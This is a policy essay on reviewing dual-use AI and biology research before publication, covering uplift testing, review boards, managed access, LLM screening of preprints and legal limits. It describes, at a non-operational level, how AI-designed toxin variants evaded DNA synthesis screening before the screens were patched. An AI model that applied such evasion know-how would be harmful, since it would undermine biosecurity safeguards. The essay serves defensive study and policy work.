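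A journal can also do less to keep information from spreading if the paper is already online. Scientists often post a preprint, a version that hasn't yet been peer reviewed, on a public server. The biology server bioRxiv screens submissions for material that might threaten health or biosecurity, but the check is quick and isn't a full review. On arXiv, where AI researchers post most of their papers, moderators mainly check that a submission is scholarly and in the right subject category.

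NIH may soon make preprints much more common. It plans to require the researchers it funds to post a manuscript no later than the day they submit it to a journal, according to UA.News' *US National Institutes of Health proposes mandatory preprints*, which summarises a report in *Nature*. Only 19% of the papers NIH helped to fund in 2024 had a preprint. For the other 81%, roughly 70,000 to 80,000 papers, editors could ask for changes before the public saw the work. NIH estimates that papers typically take at least seven months from submission to publication.

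Faster access would help other scientists, and most papers carry no security risk. But for the few that do, the proposed rule would work against the July policy, which encourages journals to look more closely before they publish. Either exempting potentially dangerous research or reviewing it at the funding stage, and settling then how the scientists could share their results, would remove the conflict.

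### AI conferences and companies

AI conferences mostly ask authors to assess their own work. ICML, a leading conference, has required an impact statement since 2024 but offers a standard sentence for authors who see no consequences worth highlighting. Reviewers can refer a paper to ethics specialists. Because many authors have already posted their papers online, a rejection usually affects a paper's prestige more than the public's access to it.

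AI companies have much more power over publication, since they can stop employees from releasing a paper. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally doesn't publish research on making models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. The same year, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, design and training method, citing competition and safety.

Companies can also delay papers for commercial reasons, even when the papers raise no safety concern. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal reviews and could hold back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategically important. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that it had become harder to publish work that might help competitors or make Google's models look bad. The company replied that it still published widely and followed a responsible disclosure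 policy.

An outsider can't easily tell which motive explains a delay, because the same finding may help both a rival and a malicious user. Company review also lacks most of what made software disclosure credible. The company chooses the reviewer, doesn't have to announce a deadline and rarely explains what anyone did with the extra time. An employee who disagrees has no appeal committee like the one the cryptographers had.

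## Testing a paper, method or dataset before it is published

Testers could evaluate a paper, method or dataset much as they evaluate a model, by measuring what people or AI systems can do with it that they can't do without it. Reviewers would then use the result to decide how to release the work. This is mostly a proposal, but its parts exist separately in uplift trials, in suggestions for review boards at AI companies, and in a biology study whose authors restricted access to some of their data.

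### From triage to a decision

Most research poses no serious security risk, so reviewers would begin with triage, a quick sorting of outputs into those that need a test and those that don't. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues) proposes that reviewers inside an AI company read a paper's abstract, skim the relevant parts and exempt it if it is clearly harmless. OpenAI's research index listed 18 publications for 2022. At such rates, Wasil and colleagues expected a company's reviewers to examine only three to ten major decisions in full.

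A journal receives far more papers than that, so its editors would need simple warning signs. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the security non-profit NTI, lists three for biological models. A model deserves more caution if its developers used new experimental data, if it can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many kinds of organism.

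For an output that shows such signs, testers would choose a threat model and a proxy task for the step that the output might make easier. They would then compare results with and without it. Experts would judge whether the task matches a real bottleneck, whether attackers could get the same knowledge elsewhere, and whether defenders would benefit too. The reviewers would then have five options:

| Decision | When it makes sense |
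|---|---|
| Publish | The output adds little to what attackers can do, or helps defenders more |
| Redact | Most of the added risk comes from a part that other scientists can do without |
| Delay | Someone can build a defence in the meantime |
| Managed access | Some researchers need the sensitive part, and an organisation can vet them |
| Withhold | The added risk is severe, and no defence is in sight |

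Authors who disagree with a decision should be able to appeal to people who took no part in it. Every restriction needs a review date, because a new vaccine, a software patch or another team's publication may remove the reason for it. The decision and any appeal have to be finished before the authors post a preprint.

### What a paper adds

A paper may be harmless to publish in a world without AI and risky in a world with it. Testers can check this by dividing people into four groups, so that they see the effect of the paper both with and without a model's help. In this invented example, each figure is the share of people who complete a proxy task:

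| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without the paper | 5% | 10% |
| With the paper | 6% | 25% |

The paper adds one percentage point for people without AI and 15 points for people with it. A novice might find the paper too technical to use, while a model without the paper might lack its central idea. When a novice has both, the paper provides the idea and the model explains how to apply it. Reviewers who tested the paper only on people without AI would miss nearly all of its effect.

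A paper may also help people with AI less than it helps people without it. If the four figures were 5% with neither, 20% with the paper alone, 22% with AI alone and 23% with both, the paper would add 15 points for people without AI but only one for people with it, because the model already supplies most of what the paper contains. Something similar may have happened in the Scale AI task where everyone received the key paper and models made no clear difference.

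The groups without the new paper should be given an older one on the same subject and equal time to read it. Otherwise, testers might credit the new paper with a benefit that any good introduction to the field would provide.

By the sample-size formula for uplift trials, such a trial would need about 100 people per group to detect the difference between 10% and 25%. To confirm that the paper helps people with AI more than people without it, testers would need about 150 people in each of the four groups. The total of about 600 is four times as many as in Active Site's laboratory trial. About 300 participants would read the unpublished paper, so a dangerous finding could leak through the trial.

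AI agents are more practical for testing most papers. Testers could run an agent hundreds of times in a sealed environment, with and without the paper, and keep the manuscript in-house by running the model on their own computers. They would need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and both sets of runs would need the same tools and token budget. These tests cover only the right-hand column of the table, and they give direct evidence only about work that an agent can do on a computer. For laboratory work, higher scores with the paper would be a reason to ask experts to examine it more closely.

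Testers could also use agents to find out what to redact. Suppose agents succeed 10% of the time without the paper, 25% with all of it, 24% with everything but its code and 12% with everything but one table of results. The table accounts for 13 of the 15 percentage points that the paper adds, so the authors could publish the code and withhold the table. Other scientists would still need some way to check the work.

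A reassuring result applies only to the models tested. A later model may explain the same paper better, so reviewers would need a safety margin, as developers do.

### Methods that make models more capable

For a new training or prompting method, the equivalent test is to run the cyber and AI research evaluations on a fixed model with public weights, with and without the method. Anyone can repeat the test on the same public weights, whereas a company can change a hosted model without notice. Both runs need the same computing budget. If a prompting method uses ten times as many tokens as an ordinary prompt, testers should allow the ordinary prompt that many tokens too.

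A rise of ten points is hard to interpret by itself. Davidson and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Their compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the method. Suppose a test score rises by *b* points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and the method adds *d* points. The gain is then:

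compute-equivalent gain = 10^(*d* ÷ *b*)

If *b* is 20 and *d* is 10, the gain is 10^0.5, or about 3.2. Publishing the method would have roughly the same effect on this test as giving everyone 3.2 times as much training compute. Most of the methods Davidson and colleagues examined had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of what the original training cost, which means many people could afford to copy such methods.

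Reviewers can also convert the gain into time. If the training compute behind public models grew fourfold each year, a 3.2-fold gain would bring the same ability forward by about ten months. Reviewers could then compare that figure with the time defenders need to prepare.

Testers should also compare the gains on dangerous and ordinary tasks. A method with a gain of 3 on both hacking and general programming is simply progress in AI, and holding it back would deprive legitimate users of a large benefit. A gain of 10 on hacking and 1.1 on programming would be a much stronger reason to restrict the method.

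The formula assumes that scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, an assumption that fails if a model can't do a task at all until it reaches a certain size. A method that does nothing for a small model may also help a large one a lot. Testing the method on models of several sizes would reveal a trend, but outsiders often can't modify the largest models.

### Datasets

To test a dataset, researchers would train one copy of a model with it and one without it. They should also train a third copy with an equal amount of unrelated, harmless data, because more data of any kind may improve a model. If only the dataset under review raises the score on a dangerous task, its contents are probably the cause.

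Developers of biological models have already run a similar test in reverse, by leaving data out. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a post by a researcher at the University of Virginia, describes two examples. ESM3, a protein model, did substantially worse on tasks involving viruses when its developers left out viral proteins, and Evo 2 was similarly weaker without data on viruses that infect eukaryotes. But these developers removed a whole class of data. A single new dataset might add little by itself and still matter when someone combines it with others.

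Fine-tuning an existing public model on each dataset is cheaper than training a large model from scratch, and closer to what an attacker would do. Testers should also measure useful abilities, such as predicting which vaccine will work, since the same measurements often show both benefits and risks.

Reviewers also have to consider what else is public. Carter and Butchello point out that a skilled person with enough computing power can recreate a model from its code and training data. Releasing both is almost the same as releasing the model. But if the training run is too expensive for most people, a developer could publish the code and data and withhold only the weights.

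### Who gains from publication

All these tests measure how much an output would help an attacker, but publishing it can also help defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the conditions that determine which effect is larger.

An attacker gains little from a paper if he would have discovered its contents himself or learned them from other attackers. He also gains little if he can't understand the paper or lacks the equipment to use it. The people who gain most can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Testers should recruit participants from this range. A model that explains technical papers extends the range to less skilled people, as in the example where a paper adds 15 points with AI and one point without it.

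Defenders gain if they learn something new from the paper, if more people start to work on a solution, if an effective solution exists and if it can spread easily. A defensive paper may also help attackers, for example by explaining how a detection system works, which could help them avoid it.

Another invented calculation shows how the two effects combine. Suppose publication would raise an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 25%, but would also lead defenders to build a protection that stops 70% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The attacker's chance after publication would be:

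0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, or 7.5%

Publication has made people slightly safer. If the protection stopped only half of the attacks, the attacker's chance would be 12.5%, higher than the 10% before publication. The protection must stop more than 60% of attacks for publication to improve security. This calculation ignores the time before the protection is ready, when the attacker's chance is the full 25%. If the researchers told only the defenders and nothing leaked, the chance would fall to 3% (10% × 0.3), so private warning is better for security than publishing or staying silent whenever defenders can act on it.

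Software flaws often meet these conditions, because patches spread quickly and attackers may well find a flaw on their own. Research on making viruses often does not meet them, because some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine.

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers borrowed their views on openness too readily from computer security. The team that built Grover, a model that writes fake news, released its code so that others could study the threat and build detectors. They argued that malicious people could easily make their own model anyway. This may have been right for Grover, but a detector doesn't fix the harm to public debate the way a patch fixes a software flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that openness probably brings smaller security benefits in AI than in software security. A new method for finding software flaws might be an exception, since defenders can use it to find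 and patch the same flaws.

They also reject a common argument for publishing, that another team will soon publish the same result. If every team reasons this way, every team publishes. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This avoids a race to the lowest standard, but a team that holds back a result may lose the credit without preventing publication, because a rival may publish it the next week.

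Wasil and colleagues propose a way to reduce the credit a team loses by delaying publication of a sensitive finding. The team would write up the finding, add a digital timestamp to prove the date, and store the paper in an encrypted private archive. It would publish when another team published something similar, or could choose to publish after a fixed period. Robert Hooke did much the same in the seventeenth century when he announced his law of springs as an anagram. The team might still have to share citations and press coverage with its rival, and someone would have to decide whether the two findings were similar enough.

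### The Paraphrase Project

The nearest real case began in the autumn of 2023, when Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing for a workshop on AI and biosecurity and wondered whether AI could disguise a known toxin. Scientists usually order DNA from specialist companies, whose software screens each order for sequences linked to toxins and pathogens. Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available design models to produce thousands of altered versions of one toxin, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. Microsoft compares this to paraphrasing a sentence, because the sequence changes while the protein's structure, and possibly its function, stays the same.

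Jacob Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening programs, ran 10,000 of the altered versions through it, and it missed nearly all of them, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025).

Horvitz and Wittmann first told the companies that could act on it. Microsoft says its researchers worked directly with the chief executives and chief scientists of two DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. The Tech, MIT's student newspaper, says Horvitz and Wittmann sent sequences to four companies. At the workshop in October 2023, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council read their paper and advised them not to distribute it.

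The researchers then agreed that they could tell anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours, because such a person would learn little from them. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same point about attackers who could discover the knowledge themselves. The researchers also modelled their approach on the emergency-response teams that handle newly discovered software flaws. They worked in secret for ten months with DNA suppliers, software makers, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*.

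To test the updated software, the Microsoft researchers generated hard-to-detect sequences, as an attacker might, and the companies checked whether the software recognised them. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the patches greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to work like the original toxin. The team didn't make any of the proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would have been poisonous. The results are good evidence that the updated software recognises more disguised sequences, but the danger of those it still misses has only been predicted by computer.

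The team published an early account in 2024, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, after a long review of what the paper could safely include. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience later described that review at a workshop of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The reviewers' opinions varied widely with their tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers tended to have too much influence, because the team removed information until everyone was satisfied.

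Requiring every reviewer to agree can block many passages even when the reviewers are reasonable. If each of eight reviewers independently has a 20% chance of objecting to a passage, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. A majority vote would avoid this, and measuring each passage's effect would give the reviewers firmer evidence to discuss.

*Science* rejected the first version of the main paper because the researchers had removed so much detail that other scientists could not have reproduced the study. The researchers consulted government agencies, international organisations and policy experts, some of whom wanted full openness while others wanted restraint. They settled on managed access, and *Science* published the paper on 2 October 2025.

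The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, controls the sensitive material. It sorts the data and code into several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the software itself. A researcher who wants access states their identity, institution and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts considers the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement with a confidentiality clause. IBBIS can make material public once the risk has passed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment so that the arrangement doesn't depend on yearly funding, and another organisation will take over if IBBIS closes.

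Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal formally accepted tiered access for an information hazard. Reviewers of the bird flu research in 2012 looked for a similar arrangement but did not find one. The Paraphrase team had more time, a willing host and funding for it. But IBBIS is not fully independent of the paper, because one of its staff was a co-author and Microsoft funds the programme. Its decisions would be easier to trust if people could appeal them to someone outside both organisations.

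The team tested the screening software but judged the manuscript by discussing it. In a publication test, the team would also have given agents different versions of the draft and measured how often the agents got past the software.

### Who should review

The proposed standing review arrangements differ mainly in who makes the judgement. Wasil and colleagues would have each AI company set up a catastrophic-risk review board, with at least one member from its technical safety, governance and security teams. The board could recommend publishing a paper, changing it or keeping it private, and each company would decide whether this advice is binding. Researchers would consult the board early, ideally before large training runs, and fill out a questionnaire about risks and alternatives to full release.

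Such a board would understand the work and could respond within about two weeks, but its members would depend on the company for their jobs. Wasil and colleagues accept that a member might hesitate to oppose a paper that the leadership is eager to publish, and that researchers may treat a questionnaire as a formality. An outside organisation could run the boards later, which would make members less hesitant but require companies to share secrets with outsiders.

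RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats, designed a more structured process for its own research. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which reviewers rate the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales. A grid converts the two ratings into one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk, each with its own recommendations. Lead scientists and managers assess a project before, during and after the work, and an independent body oversees them. The grid makes different projects easier to compare, but its result depends on the accuracy of the two ratings. A controlled test of the output could replace some of the guesswork in the probability rating.

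In September 2026, RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* recommended that federal agencies define objective criteria for dangerous gain-of-function research, which the July policy bars from federal funding. Both human experts and AI systems could apply these criteria. They would determine which research counts as dangerous, not whether a paper is safe to publish, so manuscript reviewers would have to adapt them. Clear criteria would reduce the effect of the differences in personal risk tolerance that Diggans described. If their error rates are low enough, AI reviewers could assess far more papers than people can.

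*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes that anyone who discovers a dangerous ability in an AI system should report it to a US government coordinator. The coordinator would pass important reports to the agencies and companies that can prepare a defence, before the public hears about them. In one of the paper's examples, improvements to an open-source biological design tool meaningfully boost pathogen design, and governments use the warning to follow the technology and gradually develop countermeasures.

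The proposal by O'Brien and colleagues would give a board or journal someone to call when a test finds a serious effect, which the Paraphrase researchers had to arrange for themselves. The board or journal would still have to decide whether to publish. O'Brien and colleagues also assume that good tests of dangerous abilities exist, so their proposal needs something like a publication test to supply its reports. Congress would have to appoint the coordinator and strengthen the duty to report.

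### Who should get access

Carter and Butchello's framework covers what happens after reviewers decide that a biological model is too risky for everyone to download. The level of access depends on the model's risk and on whether the user receives the whole model or only sends requests to a copy that the developer hosts:

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted copy |
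|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | Such users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Such users with a specific project that needs it | Such users with a reason for access |

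Hosting lowers the requirement by one level because the developer keeps control of the model. It also helps scientists who lack the computers or skills to run the model themselves. At level 2, a developer might check a user's email address and institution. Level 3 adds stronger proof of identity and evidence that the user works in science, such as publications. At level 4, the developer would also check the project, for example by looking at grant documents or contacting a colleague.

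The paper recommends making these checks flexible, because they favour scientists at rich, established institutions over those at new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South. The levels are also approximate. Developers choose one by comparing their model with a list of possible misuses, because most lack the expertise for a full risk assessment and the field has no settled way to test these models. Training the model with and without the sensitive data would give them a better basis for choosing.

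*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling the data instead, before anyone trains a model on it. It would sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, from 0 to 4, with more controls at each higher level. The name recalls laboratory biosafety levels. The restrictions would cover only a narrow set of new data about viruses, mainly measurements that link genetic changes to how easily a virus spreads, how severe a disease it causes or how well it avoids immunity. Scientists already accept similar rules for private medical records, such as those in the American health study All of Us.

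Controlling a dataset has an advantage over controlling a model, because one dataset may be used to train many models, and each developer makes its own decisions about access. But controls on data work only before the data becomes public, and a large amount of viral data is already available.

Under both plans, academics would do extra work for little reward. The University of Virginia researcher, who sits on promotion committees, says they have only recently begun to value open-source software and would probably not give the same credit for a model with managed access. A university laboratory would also have to pay for hosting and vetting for years after the grant ends. Carter and Butchello suggest that funders provide free or cheap computing to developers who follow the rules. This would cover part of the cost but would not make up for the lost recognition.

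*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a later post from the same university, discusses outbreaks, which would put the data rules under the most strain. The rules would restrict measurements that show how a new virus spreads and escapes immunity, and vaccine makers would need these within days. Governments could reduce the delay by approving public health laboratories in advance and naming an official who can lift the controls at once.

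## Errors, costs and legal limits of reviewing research

A reviewer can hold back a harmless paper or let a dangerous one through. Very few papers are dangerous, so even with an accurate screen, most of the papers held back will be harmless. These false alarms make review expensive and give authors a reason to avoid it.

### Screening preprints with a language model

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tested an automatic screen on bioRxiv, the biology preprint server. They first ran a keyword filter on the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025. It searched for the names of dangerous agents, for techniques and for terms from official control lists, and kept 2,361 preprints (4.5%). OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then scored the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on each of 17 criteria. The criteria covered dual-use research of concern, pathogens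 with enhanced pandemic potential, and sensitive details such as how to modify an organism. The researchers ran each assessment three times and flagged every paper that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

They flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers. At that rate, they would flag about 550 of the full set of 2,361 over the two years. A small team could read the resulting five or so papers a week.

But nobody knows how many of the 232 are dangerous, because the study had no large-scale human check. One flagged preprint investigates how bat coronaviruses spill over into other species, a legitimate public health question. The model also screened only titles and abstracts, so it could miss a dangerous paper with a bland abstract. The details needed for misuse are usually in the methods section or the supplementary files.

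The model's scores also changed from one run to the next. Sharma and colleagues measured this with a statistic that is 1 when the runs agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across the 17 criteria, and only eight reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. Agreement was lowest on whether an abstract described synthesis routes or weaponisation, which a reviewer would most need to know when deciding what to redact. Even high agreement wouldn't prove the scores right, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

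The choice of model mattered even more. Papers that passed the keyword filter scored an average of 1.16 with GPT-4.1 and 0.19 with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. A server that switched from GPT-4.1 to gpt-oss-120b without changing its cut-off would probably flag far fewer papers.

As a control, the researchers scored 500 random bioRxiv preprints that the keyword filter had rejected. These averaged only 0.02, which suggests that the filter and the model flag broadly the same subjects as sensitive. It is weaker evidence that the filter misses nothing, because even if none of the 500 was dangerous, up to 0.6% of the 50,352 rejected preprints, or about 300, could still be.

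### Why most flags would be wrong

When dangerous papers are rare, even a fairly accurate screen can flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose 10 of 10,000 papers are dangerous, and a screen catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 9 dangerous papers and about 500 harmless ones. If an expert needed two hours to check each flagged paper, the work would take about 1,000 hours, or half a year for one person working full-time.

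A second stage can reduce false alarms, but it will also miss some dangerous papers. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that the second stage flags 90% of the dangerous papers it receives and that its errors are independent of the first stage's.

| Stage | Dangerous papers | Harmless papers | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 10 | 9,990 | – |
| After the first screen | 9 | About 500 | 1.8% |
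| After a second stage that wrongly keeps 5% of harmless papers | About 8 | About 25 | 24% |
| After a second stage that wrongly keeps 1.6% of harmless papers | About 8 | About 8 | 50% |

The second stage would have to clear more than 98% of the harmless papers it receives for half the remaining flags to be correct. The two stages together would still miss about two of the ten dangerous papers.

The second stage also needs different evidence. If a similar model reads the same abstract, it will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the figures in the table will be too optimistic. Experts could read the full text instead, or testers could measure whether the paper helps an agent with a proxy task.

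Checking the papers that a screen flagged reveals its false alarms, but not the papers it missed. To estimate how many it missed, reviewers have to examine a random sample of the papers it cleared. The American policy of July 2026 allows a similar audit of up to a quarter of the grant proposals that scientists declared harmless. A wrong declaration would have at most a one-in-four chance of being audited, but the audit would also let the government estimate how common such errors are.

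### Is publication too late?

Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, thinks review at publication comes "way too late in the process". He was one of the first members of the advisory board that considered the bird flu papers. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), he argued that scientists should learn to recognise security risks before starting a project. By the time a manuscript exists, the researchers have done the experiment, colleagues may know the result, and its reviewers often don't know what the security concerns are.

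Earlier review can't replace a check before publication, because an experiment may produce a dangerous result that the researchers and their funder didn't expect. Much computational work also gets no earlier review, since it may need neither a federal grant nor a laboratory. Imperiale himself favours several imperfect layers of control, and review before publication can be one of them.

The record of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) suggests that this last layer needn't block much research. After the bird flu dispute, the society set up a committee to give sensitive papers an extra review. By the time of the workshop, its journals had asked some authors for changes but had not rejected any paper over biosafety or biosecurity. The record doesn't show whether those changes made anyone safer.

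### Posting elsewhere and discovery by others

An author who dislikes a journal's decision can submit the paper to another journal. If six journals each had an independent 70% chance of spotting a dangerous paper, there would still be an 88% chance that at least one would miss it. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a research funder, pointed out at the workshop that computational work is especially easy to move abroad. Sharma and colleagues report that fewer than 25 countries have formal oversight of dual-use research.

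Journals could warn one another about a paper, but too detailed a warning would spread the hazardous information. A funder's condition is harder to avoid because it applies wherever the author publishes. Neither measure would stop a determined author with private money. They would mainly affect authors who hadn't thought about the risk or didn't want to lose a grant, and these may well be the majority.

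Critics also say that withholding a result is pointless because someone else will find it. Shevlane and Dafoe object that every team could reason this way. Reviewers can also ask how much time withholding the result would gain. If the chance of rediscovery is constant over time and comes to 50% in any year, withholding a finding delays it by about 17 months on average. That is long enough to patch software but may be too short to develop a vaccine. If several teams are already close to the result, the delay will be much shorter.

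### Secrets in one place

A review body would collect the papers that an attacker most wants to read. If 20 people have access, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of leaking something or having their account hacked, the chance of at least one breach in a year is about 18%. With five people, it is about 5%. Reviewers can reduce the risk further by reading papers on isolated computers, deleting their copies after a decision and not compiling lists of the most dangerous findings.

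An automatic screen creates a similar problem because other people can use it too. Sharma and colleagues have released their code, so a server could run it on new submissions, but someone else could also run it on public preprints to get a ranked list of them. Screening papers before they appear avoids this problem better than searching for them afterwards, provided the server keeps the results private.

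Secrecy also suits companies, which can call a finding dangerous when they want to keep it from competitors. Outsiders need a way to check the real reason. A company could record whether it held back each paper for safety or commercial reasons, show the papers held back for safety to an outside reviewer, and publish how many papers it held back and for how long. The reviewer should also ask which defenders the company warned. If it warned nobody and has no plan to, the claim that it delayed publication to give people time to prepare is hard to believe.

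### Criticism of the July 2026 policy

The new American policy shows how review can discourage research without formally rejecting it. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls on risky pathogen research, told *Science* that agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of the *Science* report.

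ASM (2026) calls the line between banned research and research that needs a review "ambiguous as written". Scientists could lose federal funding for up to five years as a penalty, so this ambiguity gives them good reason to declare a borderline project risky or to choose a safer subject. Projects that scientists avoid proposing would not appear in a count of rejected proposals.

Universities also have to spend time reviewing research that nobody suspects is dangerous. According to the legal summary on Mondaq, they must evaluate all proposed and ongoing life-science projects and train researchers every year. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that he would rather the government paid for safer facilities and better training than risk prohibiting research that helps to detect, prevent and treat disease (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight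 of foreign collaboration*).

The projects NIH had already paused partly support the critics. 虎嗅网 reports that NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025 under the executive order that preceded the policy, and that about half involved tuberculosis. The disease spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists don't usually expect it to cause a dangerous outbreak. Some of the other projects studied antibodies and didn't use a pathogen directly. These suspensions look like false alarms, although a tuberculosis strain that resisted every antibiotic would be more serious.

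NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, defends the policy as the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), he also points to the policy's independent reviews and stronger enforcement. He has argued elsewhere that funding agencies should no longer judge their own projects. Wain-Hobson welcomes the case-by-case review of uncertain research because no list can anticipate every experiment. Under the policy, reviewers are to weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures.

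Wain-Hobson's argument is a good reason to avoid relying on a fixed list, but the definitions needn't be vague. Agencies could clarify them by publishing worked examples of projects that are and aren't covered, and RAND's proposed objective criteria would also help. Scientists would then have less reason to abandon harmless work, and reviewers could still consider experiments that nobody had foreseen.

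### Free speech in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes it very hard for the government to forbid publication in advance (prior restraint). In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let courts shut down newspapers. The court allowed for rare exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing when troop ships would sail. In 1971 it let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a ban.

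The closest legal case to a dispute over publishing a dangerous scientific paper is *United States v. The Progressive*. In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland used public sources and interviews to write an article for the magazine about how hydrogen bombs work. The government asked a federal court to block it. Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned publication in March, reasoning that wrongly allowing the article could contribute to nuclear war, a greater harm than wrongly restricting the magazine's freedom to publish. The magazine appealed, but in September a newspaper published a letter containing similar information. The government then dropped the case, and the article appeared in November.

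The ban lasted about six months and ended because someone else disclosed the information. No higher court decided whether the ban was constitutional, so both sides can still cite the case.

In the *Progressive* case, the government relied on an unusual law, the Atomic Energy Act. The act treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as "restricted data" unless officials have declassified it, and this can include work by someone who has never seen a government secret. It also lets the government ask a court to prevent disclosure. Biology, chemistry and AI have no equivalent category. Congress could try to create one, but courts would have to decide the question that the case left open.

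### Computer code and export control

Publishing can also count as an export, because people abroad can read what appears online. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, since the law then treated encryption software as a weapon, and he sued in 1995.

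In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled two to one that the export licensing system for encryption was an unconstitutional prior restraint on Daniel Bernstein's source code, because it gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline and lacked adequate court review. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules in 2000, and the case ended in 2003 without a final decision on the main question. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

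The withdrawn opinion is not binding, but it shows that a compulsory review would probably need narrow criteria, a short deadline and a quick appeal to a judge to survive in court. The argument for source code may not extend to model weights, because programmers read code to understand one another's ideas, but nobody can read billions of parameters that way.

Current export rules do not restrict most academic publication. They generally exempt unclassified technology and software that is already public or that comes from fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Under a 1985 presidential directive, fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should use classification when national security requires control.

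Research may lose the export-control exemption for fundamental research if a university accepts a contract that lets a sponsor block publication for security reasons. Sharing the work with foreign colleagues could then require a licence. A university should check this before it agrees to a binding review.

These limits apply mainly to the government. A private journal can reject a paper, and a company can stop employees from releasing one. The government can also require review by contract. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld an agreement that required a former CIA officer to submit his writing for review. Employees and grant holders who accept such terms therefore have weaker grounds for objecting than independent scientists do.

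### Bird flu and Dutch export law

In 2012 the Dutch government told Ron Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send the revised manuscript of his bird flu paper to *Science* in the United States. European Union law restricts exports of technical information about certain pathogens but exempts basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. Fouchier applied under protest and got the licence.

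Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the licence requirement. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, partly because it considered the research too practical to count as basic. In 2015 an appeals court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds, since Fouchier already had his licence, without answering the main question. The EU replaced its export regulation in 2021 but kept both exemptions. A European scientist with a similar paper could therefore still need a licence, depending on how officials interpret "basic".

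### Hundreds of papers at a time

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A review board designed for a few papers a month could not handle such a batch without changing how it works.

Reading each of the 722 manuscripts for 15 minutes would take about 180 hours. Fully testing them would be much more expensive. If testers ran an agent 100 times with each paper and 100 times without it, at $50 per run, the tests would cost $10,000 per paper and about $7.2 million in total. If reviewers sent only 5% of the papers for testing after triage, the total would fall to about $360,000. Testers could save more by using the same control runs for several papers on one subject.

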